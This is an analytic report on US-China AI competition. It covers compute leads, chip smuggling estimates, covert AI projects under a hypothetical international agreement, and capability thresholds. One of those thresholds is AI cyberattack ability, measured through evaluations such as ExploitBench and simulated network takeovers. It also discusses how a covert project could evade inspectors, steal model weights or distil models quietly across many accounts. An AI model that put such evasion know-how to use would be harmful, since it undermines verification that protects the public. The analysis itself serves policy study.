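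At the tenfold annual rate of progress in methods, a six-to-one advantage is worth a little over nine months. But national totals include many chips that aren't used for the most advanced models. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* (2026) makes this point about the world as a whole, and OpenAI's 1.7 million H100e are less than a tenth of the 20 million. CSIS thinks the main question is whether China can concentrate enough compute for one of its labs to match American capabilities.

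China could narrow the American lead by concentrating its chips in one project, as the AI Futures Project showed in 2025. It estimated that the United States had 75 percent of the world's advanced AI chips and China 15 percent, a fivefold difference. If China gathered two-thirds of its share into one national project, that project would have 10 percent of the world's compute. The leading American company might have 15 to 20 percent, only 1.5 to 2 times as much. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, the American lead would shrink from about eight months to between two and four.

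Chinese companies were far from that position in 2025, when Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Individual sites differ just as much. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) describes a data center in Inner Mongolia with a capacity of 81,000 H100 equivalents, about 7 percent of that of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch AI expects Horinger to reach 141,000 in early 2028, but it also reports that the record for a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If that continues, the expanded Horinger will have less than 3 percent of the largest site's capacity.

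The world's stock of AI compute is growing so quickly that any total is out of date within months. Epoch AI finds that quarterly additions have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped 2 million H100e of the TPU chips it makes for Google, about 70 percent of ChinaTalk's figure for China's entire stock. Anthropic's spending on compute is rising fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold.

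These growth rates allow a rough check against the calendar lags. If methods improve g-fold a year for everyone and the leader's compute grows c-fold a year, the leader was at the follower's present level log(R)/log(g × c) years ago. With a tenfold gap in compute (R = 10), a tenfold yearly improvement in methods and the fourfold growth that Epoch AI estimates for OpenAI in 2024 and 2025, the lag is seven and a half months. Epoch AI measured an average lag of seven months for China. If methods improved only threefold a year, the calculated lag would be 11 months. The agreement between the first figure and the measured lag is encouraging, but distillation may have shortened the measured lag, and the tenfold compute gap is only approximate.

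### Methods that need scale

The conversion to years assumes that a better method multiplies everyone's effective compute by the same factor. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) found evidence against this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They trained small language models with and without the main innovations of the past decade. Most of the innovations gave small gains that were about the same at every model size tested, and together they gave less than a tenfold gain.

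The big exception was the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, which replaced the older LSTM. Its advantage grew with the size of the training run. In Epoch AI's account of the results, the Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM at 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate to the training runs of 2023 and estimate that methods had become 3,360 times as efficient as the LSTM. For very small runs, the gain was less than 100-fold.

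The size of a lead in effective compute can depend on which algorithm is used as the baseline. If two projects both train Transformers, one with 10^15 operations and the other with 30 times as many, the larger project is 30 times ahead in Transformer training compute. But it is about 120 times ahead when measured by the compute LSTMs would need to match each project's result.

Rates of progress have the same problem. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of modern models, each trained with more compute than the last, whose efficiency grows by 63 percent a year relative to the LSTM but doesn't grow relative to a standard Transformer. The yearly gain over the LSTM comes entirely from using a scalable method with more chips, so a covert project that can't add chips would miss that part of the measured progress. If new methods multiply the leader's efficiency by ten each year but a small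 project's by only three, the project in the earlier example needs 4.2 years instead of 2.

It is hard to say how much a hidden project would lose. The largest Transformers in the experiments had 29 million parameters (adjustable internal numbers), and Epoch AI objects that the results rest on extrapolating across five orders of magnitude. Even a project with a hundredth of a leading company's chips would train far larger models than those in the experiments, so it would get much of the benefit of scale. MIRI's catch-up figures also come from actual models that matched earlier ones with less compute. Epoch AI thinks better data may explain much of that kind of progress, including the past year's gains in capability, which came without much growth in training compute.

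### When the exchange rate changes

A new method can also increase what a given amount of compute achieves, as reasoning models did in 2024. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the switch to reasoning was equivalent to using ten times as much compute in the main phase of training, though each answer then took considerably more compute. At a rate of tenfold growth a year, a follower that copied the idea gained a year's worth of progress almost at once.

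DeepSeek, for example, came close to OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, within months. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-R1 took 4 × 10^24 operations to train and guesses that o1 took ten times as many. Under the formula, a project that far behind would take about a year to catch up. The comparison somewhat overstates DeepSeek's progress, since the two models were close only on some benchmarks and DeepSeek may have learned from OpenAI's outputs. Still, anyone who had counted only chips would have overestimated the lead.

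The same thing could happen to the leader of an international agreement. Inspectors may be able to estimate a hidden project's chips from its electricity use, but they have no comparable way to see a method its researchers have kept secret. If that method is ten times as efficient as the leader's, a hundredfold lead in hardware is only a tenfold lead in effective compute.

### What compute buys

*AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, asks whether a country with ten times its adversary's AI computing could make scientific discoveries at a decisively faster pace, and leaves the question open. A tenfold advantage might bring only a moderate gain in national power if capabilities improve gently as resources grow, but a much smaller advantage could be decisive if capabilities jump at certain points. The paper also describes an intermediate case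 of "spiky" AI, which is extraordinary in a few fields, such as cybersecurity, and ordinary elsewhere.

A country must also be able to redirect its compute. Pruet and colleagues propose measuring "Compute Mobilization Latency", the time from a government's decision to use computing for a national purpose until the capacity is available. For a leader trying to neutralize a covert project, this delay is part of the time it takes to act, because chips serving commercial customers can't be used to search for a hidden data center until they are reassigned.

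Their example of a sudden jump is military planning, where some moves look attractive at first and turn out badly only several steps later. Suppose an AI must plan ten steps ahead to recognize a trap. An AI that improves from planning three steps ahead to eight still falls into it, while one that improves from eight to eleven avoids it and can set such traps for others. The second improvement might take less additional compute than the first, and an observer could not tell from the ratio between two countries' chips which of them had made it.

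## A lead counted by capabilities reached

Counting a lead by capability thresholds means listing what the leader's AI can do that the follower's can't. If neither side's AI can break into a well-defended network, a six-month lead in hacking does not get the leader inside. But even a lead of a few weeks gives the leader an option the follower lacks if only the leader's AI can break in.

A hacking test called ExploitBench shows how counting the capabilities a model has reached differs from comparing scores. It gives an AI model 41 known flaws in the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript, and measures how far the model gets toward turning each one into a working attack. The last stage is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker hijack the target. Reaching only the earlier stages is of little use to an attacker who wants to take over a computer. Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind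 US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reported that Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 32.2 percent in July 2026, about 42 percent of the 76.2 percent average for top US models. But UK AISI and CAISI, the British and American government institutes that ran the test, found that the US models achieved code execution on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws and K3 on none.

### Gradual, abrupt and uneven gains

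Pruet and colleagues use two imaginary nations to explain why it matters whether AI improves gradually, abruptly or unevenly. One leads in AI and can either race ahead or agree to keep rough parity. The other is permanently behind and can either attack the leader's AI program or wait.

If gains are gradual, a small lead brings a small advantage. The nation that is behind then has little reason to attack, because it would lose by attacking and can tolerate what happens if it doesn't. The leader also can't expect a few months' head start to make a covert project harmless.

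If gains are abrupt, a small lead can decide the outcome when a threshold lies between the two sides. Holding such a lead is dangerous because the weaker nation may prefer to attack before the leader crosses the threshold. If it can't attack, it has a strong motive to start a covert project. Pruet and colleagues think a nation is less likely to strike first if it believes it will have time to respond to whatever the leader develops.

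When capabilities improve unevenly, a group with a small general lead can have a large lead or a deficit in a particular field. Pruet and colleagues observed in February 2026 that improvements in mathematics, coding and writing had tended to arrive together. If that continued, the first group to cross one threshold would be the first to cross many. Kimi K3 was a partial exception five months later. It was about three months behind the closed frontier by Raschka's general measure, but it could not complete any attack on ExploitBench. A covert project could also make its capabilities uneven on purpose by putting all its effort into one dangerous field.

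The amount of computing needed to reach a threshold also matters. Pruet and colleagues expect that if an important threshold takes far more computing than anyone has yet invested, only the United States and perhaps China could reach it. If it takes very little, small groups could reach it too, and even an enormous lead in compute would not delay a hidden project for long.

### Seeing past the trap

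In the same paper's planning example, only a side that plans far enough ahead can recognize a trap, so gradual improvement in planning could produce an abrupt gain. Pruet and colleagues define a planning horizon as the number of successive decisions whose consequences a system can reliably evaluate, given realistic limits on time, compute and information. Their example of a trap is the reorganization of military supply lines. An opponent whose horizon is too short makes the move because it looks favorable at every step the opponent can see.

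Traps can be worth setting even if most of them fail. If a trap gains G when it works and costs c when the opponent declines, and it works with probability p, it is worth setting when

p > c / (G + c)

If the leader would gain ten times as much from success as it would lose from a refusal, it needs only a better than 1 in 11 chance of success. Pruet and colleagues therefore expect traps to become more common when one side believes the other's horizon is short, especially as AI makes traps easier to design.

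A leader might use this against a covert project by setting up a company that sells smuggled chips. The first orders arrive on time and save the project months of work. After several more orders, the leader can work out the project's location from the pattern of deliveries, which a better planner would have prevented by buying elsewhere.

The sudden jump in the example happens only if many traps have about the same depth. If their depths were spread evenly between 1 and 50 steps, planning 11 steps ahead instead of 10 would expose only another 2 percent of them, and the advantage would grow gradually. Pruet and colleagues refer to "typical trap depths" but don't measure any. Their example shows how a threshold could arise in strategy, but there is no evidence yet that one exists.

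### Automated AI research

Automated AI research may be the most important threshold because it could start a feedback loop, but people draw the line in very different places. Dean (2025), in *Security Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario *AI 2027*, imagines a model that speeds up AI research 1,000-fold by December 2027. Anthropic's threshold for "dramatic acceleration" is far lower. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the company's July 2026 safety policy requires that capabilities be advancing, or that Anthropic expect them to advance, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research. The cause must also plausibly be AI doing the research rather than more compute or other inputs.

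One way to test for this is to give models the kind of work researchers do. Kinniment and colleagues found that public models succeeded about half the time on checkable tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours. On coding and optimization tasks, models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested. They did much worse when the work required judgment. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results suggest that AI can do much of a researcher's daily work but isn't yet good at choosing what to work on.

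The other way is to measure how fast a company is progressing, as METR did at Anthropic in October 2026. METR's central estimate was that the pace had doubled, which equals Anthropic's threshold, but the plausible range extends above and below it. Anthropic wrote in the filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not see the unredacted assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it.

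They could disagree even if they accepted the same numbers. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80 percent of the increase, as METR guesses, AI alone has raised the pace to about 1.8 times its earlier level. That falls short if AI alone has to double the pace. Cotra's description requires the overall pace to double and AI to be a plausible cause, so Anthropic has probably crossed the threshold if METR's central estimate is right.

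A threshold defined by a rate of progress is also hard to recognize quickly. A company needs months of results to distinguish a lasting change of pace from one unusually good model. Even with extensive access, METR reported that much of the evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways. Anthropic says it redacted the assessment to avoid helping other AI developers move faster. A leader that proves it has automated its research may therefore help its followers do the same.

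Evidence about other developers is much scarcer. Mowshowitz considers METR's findings consistent with OpenAI's statements. A covert project would publish no such statements and let in no evaluators, so the leader would have to guess whether the project had crossed the capability threshold.

### Superhuman hacking

Superhuman hacking has no agreed definition. Dean proposes a "hacking horizon", which is T if an AI can solve half of the hacking tasks that would take a top professional team of five people time T. Dean also counts "top-hacker-equivalents", the size of the expert team that an AI could replace by doing 95 percent of the team's tasks more cheaply or faster.

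In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses a less demanding standard. It estimates how long each task would take one expert and finds the task length at which a model succeeds 80 percent of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, that length was 16 minutes. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this task length had been doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, its estimate of the doubling time was 4.7 months. Two models that appeared in April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, were well above both trends.

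AISI has too few long tasks to measure precisely how capable Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 are. Its longest task would take an expert 12 hours, and only six tasks would take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even though AISI limited it to 2.5 million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six every time. A model that gets every question right could be slightly or vastly better than the test requires.

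AISI also built a harder test called The Last Ones, a simulated company network with about 20 computers. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. But nobody defends the simulated network, and setting off an alarm has no consequences. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks once someone has given it access, and that its ability against well-defended systems is unknown. Succeeding against such easy targets is still some way from replacing Dean's team of five.

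### What Mythos Preview could do

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026. Through a program called Project Glasswing, it gave the model only to selected organizations so that they could find and fix flaws in their own software. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence and separated two skills an attacker needs, finding flaws and exploiting them.

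For exploitation, Epoch AI combined about 15 benchmarks into one index and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of that trend, with a 90 percent interval of 3 to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months. These figures measure how early each score arrived relative to the trend, not a lead over any actual competitor. The two models were only about four months apart on that trend, and their intervals overlap.

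It was less clear whether Mythos Preview was much better at finding flaws. Across 21 notable organizations, the number of serious vulnerabilities reported was 2.4 times the 2025 baseline in April and 3.6 times in May. But Project Glasswing came with up to $100 million in credits for using the model, so earlier models might have found many of the same flaws on a similar budget. The startup AISLE claims that even some small open models can recognize several of the flaws Anthropic showcased. In curl, a heavily audited software library, Mythos Preview found just one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms.

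Whether this was "superhuman" depends on the standard. Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, rated Mythos Preview as good as elite security researchers but saw no entirely new kinds of flaws in what it found. The security company Palo Alto Networks said that frontier models had done a year's worth of penetration testing (simulated attacks on its own systems) in under three weeks. An attacker that can find familiar kinds of flaws that quickly may not need new ones.

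A model can cross a threshold while staying on trend. In *Claude Mythos #3*, Mowshowitz thought Mythos Preview was roughly what to expect from a larger model given the time that had passed, but also thought it made AI hacking "quite scary". foxphilip, in *5 Takes on Mythos*, called it a "dangerous threshold effect". Epoch AI's estimate of seven months suggests a bigger departure from trend than Mowshowitz saw, though the low end of its interval is only three months.

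### How soon others caught up

OpenAI caught up with one version of Mythos Preview almost immediately. On AISI's expert-level tasks, GPT-5.5 scored 71.4 percent and Mythos Preview 68.6 percent, according to dig.watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. AISI had earlier reported 73 percent for Mythos Preview, so the difference is too small to show which model is better. GPT-5.5 also became the second model to finish The Last Ones.

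But some of these comparisons used an early version of Mythos Preview. The version given to Glasswing's members was much stronger. It finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower, a second network that no model had finished before, in 3 of 10. Epoch AI thinks this mix-up explains part of the dispute over how special Mythos was. Another part came from older tests on which both models already scored near the maximum.

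Reports on Chinese models need the same care. In June, *Chinese AI is now on par with Anthropic in terms of cybersecurity* (2026) repeated a *Wall Street Journal* report that Zhipu AI's GLM-5.2 matched Mythos in some bug-finding scenarios. Mythos's own improvement at bug-finding was unclear, so matching it there is little evidence of comparable skill at exploitation. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found GLM-5.2 roughly level with closed models that were four to seven months old, all of which predate Mythos Preview.

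The Last Ones allows the fairest comparison, because AISI used the same network and the same limit of 100 million tokens for each attempt.

| Model | Date | Attempts finished, out of 10 | Average steps, out of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 0 | 16 |
| Mythos Preview, early version | April 2026 | 3 | 22 |
| Mythos Preview, Glasswing version | April 2026 | 6 | not given |
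| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 2, later 3 | not given |
| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | not given | 11 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 1 | 17 |
| Best closed models | July 2026 | 6 and 7 | 28.5 |

Kimi K3 finished the network once. If the threshold is finishing at all, the best Chinese model was 100 days behind, the time between Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview and Moonshot's release of K3 on July 16. But K3 had not caught up in the average number of steps. Its average of 17 was close to that of Opus 4.6, which was five months old, and well below even the early version of Mythos Preview.

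CyScenarioBench, a set of complete attacks built by the security company Irregular, shows a similar pattern. At the end of 2025, every publicly evaluated model scored zero on it. Mythos Preview scored 29.2 percent. Kimi K3 has since solved some of the scenarios too, but Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* finds the best closed models are still much more reliable over long operations.

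Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, may have closed much of this gap. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that it scored 81 percent on a hacking test where K3 had scored 33. It would have scored 90.5 percent if Moonshot had not removed material about cyberattacks from the training data. K3's 33 percent is close to its score on ExploitBench. If the hacking test was ExploitBench and the conditions were similar, K3.1 Pro did better in October than the average of the top US models in July. That would put a Chinese model at or near Mythos Preview's level after about six and a half months.

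Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as Kimi K3 with much more post-training, the stage that refines a model after its main training run. The improvement took 14 weeks, so a covert project could make a similar one between two inspections without starting a large new training run.

In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry puts another Chinese model, GLM-5.3, level with the closed frontier of six to seven months earlier. Six to seven months before October 2026 is March or April, just when Mythos Preview abruptly advanced the frontier. If the estimated lag is off by a few weeks, GLM-5.3 could match the frontier from either before or after that advance.

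### When a threshold has been crossed

A model that succeeds in one attempt out of ten has a 35 percent chance (0.9^10) of failing ten times in a row. If that happens, evaluators who run only ten attempts would wrongly conclude that it can't do the task. They may also give it too few tokens to succeed. AISI found that performance on its simulated networks was still improving at 100 million tokens and would probably improve further with more.

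A cautious leader should therefore assume a rival may have crossed a threshold before any test shows it. The rival may also keep its best models private. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* that China quite possibly had private systems that were "really, really good".

Even a correctly dated crossing leaves the leader less time than the gap between the two dates suggests:

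usable time = gap between crossings − time to recognize − time to act

In the Mythos case, the gap was 100 days if we count Kimi K3's single success. Anthropic recognized the threshold early because it was testing its own model, and defenders started work at once. They found many more flaws than usual in April and May, but users stay exposed until the software's makers fix a flaw and the users install the fix. In June, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand warned that AI capable of crippling governments and businesses was months away, not years. That month, the US Commerce Department placed export controls on two newer Anthropic models, and Anthropic responded by ending everyone's access to them, though anyone could still download GLM-5.2.

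Theft could reduce the gap to almost nothing. In Dean's scenario, the United States leads by about six months until China steals the best American model in early 2027. China then reaches every capability threshold that model has crossed without having to do the research itself.

The leader may also need to exceed a capability threshold by more than the covert project does. At Kimi K3's success rate of one in ten, 22 independent attempts have a 90 percent chance of at least one success. AISI estimates that an attempt with GLM-5.2 costs $46, and 22 attempts at that price would cost about $1,000. A reckless project that attacks many weak targets can accept 21 failures, but a leader that wants to disable a hidden data center probably can't, because the first failure may warn its operators.

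## What a covert project could have

How far a covert project can get depends on the chips it can hide and the methods it can copy. There is more evidence about the chips. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and smugglers have evaded the restrictions on a large scale.

### Chips that have already gone missing

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about a third of the computing power in China and 3 percent of the world's. It is roughly what the American company xAI had at the time.

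Epoch AI estimated chip smuggling into China in two ways, by estimating how many chips were diverted from legitimate supply chains and how many were sold to buyers in China. The two figures should roughly match, since each smuggled chip has to be diverted and then sold.

For the departures, Epoch AI collected allegations from indictments and news investigations, covering almost 300,000 H100e in total. Two cases account for about nine-tenths of that. In one, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware to a front company that was sending it on to China. The other concerns Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors. Nvidia found only about 86,000 of them at Megaspeed's sites.

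Some of these chips may never have reached China, so Epoch AI discounts the total. It assumes, for example, that between half and all of the Supermicro hardware arrived. It then scales the total up to account for undetected smuggling, the largest source of uncertainty. Epoch AI guesses that between 10 and 80 percent of diversion is detected, with a median of 25 percent, based partly on how often authorities catch tax evasion and corporate fraud. The true total would be ten times the known amount if 10 percent is detected, but only a quarter larger if 80 percent is. This method gives a median of about 530,000 H100e.

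To estimate the sales, Epoch AI multiplied the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each handles. In 2024, the *Wall Street Journal* reported more than 70 distributors and the *New York Times* found nearly 100 stores that claimed to have the chips. The model uses 38 to 150 sellers for that year, each handling between about 200 and 12,000 chips. It also adds roughly a fifth for chips that buyers import without a dealer. The median estimate is about 700,000 H100e.

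The two methods roughly agree, which is reassuring, but they aren't independent, because they share some of the same cases and both depend heavily on what journalists found. ChinaTalk's estimate of 452,000 H100e was lower than Epoch AI's but well within its range. The two estimates differ more on the chips' power than on their number, because Epoch AI thinks about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were Nvidia's newer and faster Blackwell models.

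Smuggling on this scale shows that buyers can get hundreds of thousands of chips past one government's controls, but not that anyone could keep them hidden afterward. Selling the chips is legal inside China, and the customers include ordinary businesses. One broker's $120 million order for a Chinese appliance company was so large that Nvidia sent people to inspect the installation. A government planning a covert project would have to gather such chips from their owners or divert new ones, without leaving a trail that inspectors could follow.

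### How many chips a state could hide

In *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project's July 2026 scenario, the United States and China jointly control the supply of new chips, trace existing ones, and move them to data centers that both sides can inspect. *Introducing Plan A* estimates that they could trace 98.5 percent of existing chips, because most are in enormous data centers and chip companies' customer records lead to the rest. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarizing an interview with Kokotajlo, similarly say that about 99 percent of AI compute is in large data centers that countries could declare.

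The scenario's model of covert projects assumes that China competently diverts chips starting a year before the agreement, and that the United States competently enforces the agreement. China could then acquire an estimated 0.1 to 1.4 percent of the world's AI compute (80 percent interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation.

The number of chips depends on how large the world's stock is by then. The AI Futures Project assumes about 200 million H100e at the start of 2029, roughly nine times the world total implied by Epoch AI's figures for the end of 2025. On that assumption, the range is 200,000 to 2.8 million H100e.

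In the branch of the scenario where China cheats, the project has about 500,000 H100e, or 0.25 percent of the world total. A reader discussing the model quoted a median of 1.5 million, or 0.75 percent. Both figures are within the range, but they seem to measure different things. According to a reply in the same discussion, the 1.5 million is before accounting for detection, while the 500,000 is the size of the one project that the branch follows. The figures may also come from different versions of the model. Timewell, a company that published a guide to the scenario, found updates to the scenario's supplements as late as September 23.

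The authors expect even a well-run diversion to leave the project with about a thirtieth of the compute the leading labs had before the agreement. For a project with 500,000 H100e, this implies a leading lab with 15 million, or 7.5 percent of the world total, which is about OpenAI's share at the end of 2025. For a project with 1.5 million, the lab would need 45 million, more than a fifth of the total. The 30-fold gap therefore fits the smaller project better, unless the largest labs' shares grow a lot by 2029.

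The top of the model's range, 1.4 percent, is less than half the share of the world's compute that Epoch AI estimates smugglers had brought to China by 2025. The two figures may be consistent, since joint control of the chip factories should make diversion harder than export controls that only one side enforces. If all 660,000 smuggled H100e still worked in 2029, they would provide more compute than the branch's entire covert project, although they would be only a third of one percent of the world total by then. This falling share helps a leader that wants to outgrow the project, but it helps much less if the project needs only a fixed amount of compute to become dangerous.

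Old chips may not last, however. One participant in the discussion of the plan thought that most AI chips break after about five years of use. If so, a project lasting more than a decade would have to replace its whole stock at least twice while inspectors watched the factories that make new chips.

The AI Futures Project estimates a chance of around 10 percent that such a project reaches "top-expert-dominating AI" undetected before 2040. Such AI would match the best human experts while being cheaper and faster. The AI Futures Project puts the chance that the agreement itself will collapse or seriously weaken by then at roughly 50 percent.

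Some readers doubt that either country would attempt a covert project. One argued that governments frightened enough to sign such an agreement would be too frightened of AI to break it. Another replied that fear mainly affects where the two sides set the limit, and that each would still be tempted to gain an advantage by going somewhat beyond it, however low it was. This is the prisoners' dilemma again, and the reply seems right, although governments sometimes keep promises they could profitably break.

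The AI Futures Project argues that a covert project with less than a 10 percent chance of winning wouldn't be worth attempting. A reader of its blog objected that China would come out ahead anyway, because the agreement slows America down. That is a reason for China to sign, but China could get the same benefit without cheating. A covert project would put that benefit at risk, since the United States might abandon the agreement if it found out.

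### A year's work in thirteen years

The most pointed criticism of the model came from a reader who questioned its dates. In the scenario, superintelligence arrives in 2031 if the race continues, while the restrictions would take full effect in early 2030. A covert project starting when they do would be about a year's work away from superintelligence. But the reader calculated from the cheating branch that the project would reach expert-level AI only around 2043 and superintelligence around 2044. The reader asked why one year of work should take more than ten, especially when the sanctioned projects would be publishing their research for anyone to use.

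The paper argues that AI progress depends heavily on compute. The covert project it considers has 500,000 H100e, while the world has 200 million, about half of which is devoted to AI research. The project therefore has 1/200 of the world's AI research compute.

Gan's formula gives a way to check whether this is enough to explain the delay. The pace of progress is proportional to research compute raised to the power ε, so a project with 1/200 of the compute needs 200^ε times as long, all else equal. If ε is one half, a year's work takes such a project about 14 years, which is close to the scenario's dates.

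But comparing the covert project with the whole world probably overstates how long the project would take. Companies racing toward superintelligence would keep many of their discoveries secret, so each would depend mostly on its own compute. A leading lab would have 30 times the covert project's compute, and the same formula then gives 5.5 years instead of 14. Getting back to about 13 years would require an ε of 0.75. The reply is reasonable, but it works only if research is very sensitive to compute or if the racing companies would have shared most of their findings.

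The date also helps explain the 10 percent. A project expected to reach expert-level AI in 2043 would have to be larger, faster or luckier than forecast to get there before 2040, and it would have to stay hidden the whole time.

Other critics think the model could be wrong by far more than a few years, because someone might discover a method that makes AI superhuman on modest hardware. If the discoverer published it, even a tiny covert project could use it. One participant replied that about 90 percent of progress in methods depends on large amounts of compute. Experiments by Gundlach and colleagues support a similar claim about the past decade, when the most important innovation gave much smaller gains in small training runs than in large ones. According to the scenario, sudden improvements that work with far less compute than frontier projects use have also been rare.

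New hardware could have a similar effect. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog expects analog computing, which uses physical processes directly instead of simulating them digitally, to become practical between 2030 and 2035. The reader estimates that it could be six to ten orders of magnitude more efficient. Even a much smaller gain would upset an agreement that relies on tracking today's chips and data centers. But this forecast extrapolates from laboratory examples, and making the chips in quantity would require new factories.

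### What publication gives away

The project may not have to do most of its own research, although the dispute over dates assumes that it does. It could also benefit from *leakage*, the flow of a leader's methods or models to a follower through publication, theft or copying. The agreement in *AI 2040* would deliberately increase publication.

Under what the scenario calls total research transparency, companies would publish how they train their models and what is happening in their research clusters. They would keep customers' conversations private and would not release the models' weights. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* supports the idea because people could learn which research is frightening and stop it. Covert projects would also learn of any new approach to AI immediately, a drawback the scenario accepts.

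To limit what covert projects gain from published research, the plan has sanctioned projects improve mainly through larger training runs, which a project short of chips can't imitate. Regulators would also steer research toward advances that are hard to copy, such as huge collections of training tasks, software designed for particular hardware, and methods that work only at a large scale. Publishing also reduces the reward for inventing better methods, since competitors could use them at once. This is an advantage under the plan, which aims to slow progress in methods.

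By contrast, Scher and colleagues' draft agreement would prohibit both research toward superintelligence and research that makes the agreement harder to verify. The latter would presumably include research into training powerful models on hardware too small for inspectors to track. If the ban worked, there would be fewer discoveries to leak.

One participant in the AI 2040 discussion proposed allowing research to continue but restricting the results to people with security clearances, with Chinese officials present in American labs and American officials in Chinese ones. Another participant pointed out that both governments would then learn about any breakthrough, and they are the ones most capable of running a large covert project. This secrecy would protect the agreement against small groups but do little to protect it against its two main parties.

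Companies also publish finished models. A covert project can download the best open-weight model, which is about three months behind the closed frontier by Raschka's measure, and skip the training that went into it. An agreement could forbid future releases but couldn't recall the copies people already have. A critic of the transparency plan worries that newly published techniques could make these old models much more dangerous.

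### Theft and distillation

A covert project can steal what the leader refuses to publish. The Cipher Brief describes the case of Ding, a Google employee. Within weeks of the first theft, a Beijing company offered Ding a job as chief technology officer, at about $14,800 a month plus bonuses and stock. A year later, Ding founded a startup to train large AI models. Google didn't know about either job when it detected unauthorized uploads in December 2023.

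Ding told a Shanghai talent program that the startup would help China build computing infrastructure that meets international standards. The case is therefore evidence of stolen know-how, not a stolen model. It also involved only one employee, and a state could do much more. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* describes SL5, the highest security level in a RAND Corporation report. SL5 is meant to withstand the world's most capable cyber-espionage organizations, which have more than 1,000 staff, including hackers, saboteurs and human spies, and can run years-long operations. Sella Nevo, the report's lead author, thinks a "Manhattan Project" for AI would need SL5 to protect itself from a rival such as China.

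*AI 2040* would protect weights partly by limiting how fast data can leave a data center. According to *Introducing Plan A*, sending a model's weights out over the network would take decades, and guards would search people for storage devices. The speed limit may be hard to combine with serving customers. A trillion-parameter model takes up about a terabyte at one byte per parameter. For the transfer to take 20 years, the data center could send out only about 1,600 bytes a second, or a few hundred words. A busy data center sends its customers far more text than that. The limit could work for much larger models, or if filters could reliably distinguish weights from ordinary answers.

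A rival can copy capabilities from the leader's model through distillation, which needs only the answers the model gives to customers. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* notes reports that DeepSeek and other leading Chinese developers have done this with American models. It also examined three years of procurement documents from the Chinese military, which is adopting commercial models from companies including DeepSeek and Alibaba. Capabilities copied by a private company can therefore reach a government project without the government itself spying.

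In a policy paper about competition with China up to 2028, Anthropic blames distillation and evasion of export controls for keeping Chinese developers so close to the frontier. It thinks stopping both might secure an American lead of 12 to 24 months. That would be 5 to 17 months more than the average lag of seven months that Epoch AI measured for 2023 to 2025. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, the extra months would multiply the American lead in effective compute by 2.6 to 26.

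This factor is only a rough guide to how much distillation helps, because it also includes the effect of smuggled chips and because Anthropic has a commercial interest in stopping others from copying its models. Epoch AI guesses that distillation reduces what a follower needs several-fold, but probably not tenfold. That estimate is narrower, and Epoch AI has less of a stake in the answer.

A sanctioned project would have trouble preventing distillation if it let the public use its models. *Introducing Plan A* says that the models developed under the agreement would be available to everyone. The AI Futures Project expects monitoring to make it very hard for a covert project to use them for AI research unnoticed. Distillation may be harder to spot if the covert project spreads its questions over many accounts and makes them look like ordinary work.

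An example shows how much of a compute lead each form of leakage could remove. Suppose the leader has 30 times the covert project's hardware and its unpublished methods are ten times as efficient, so its lead in effective compute is 300-fold. Suppose too that distillation would save the project a factor of four in compute, in line with Epoch AI's guess. The last column uses the earlier conversion from compute to time, with methods improving tenfold a year.

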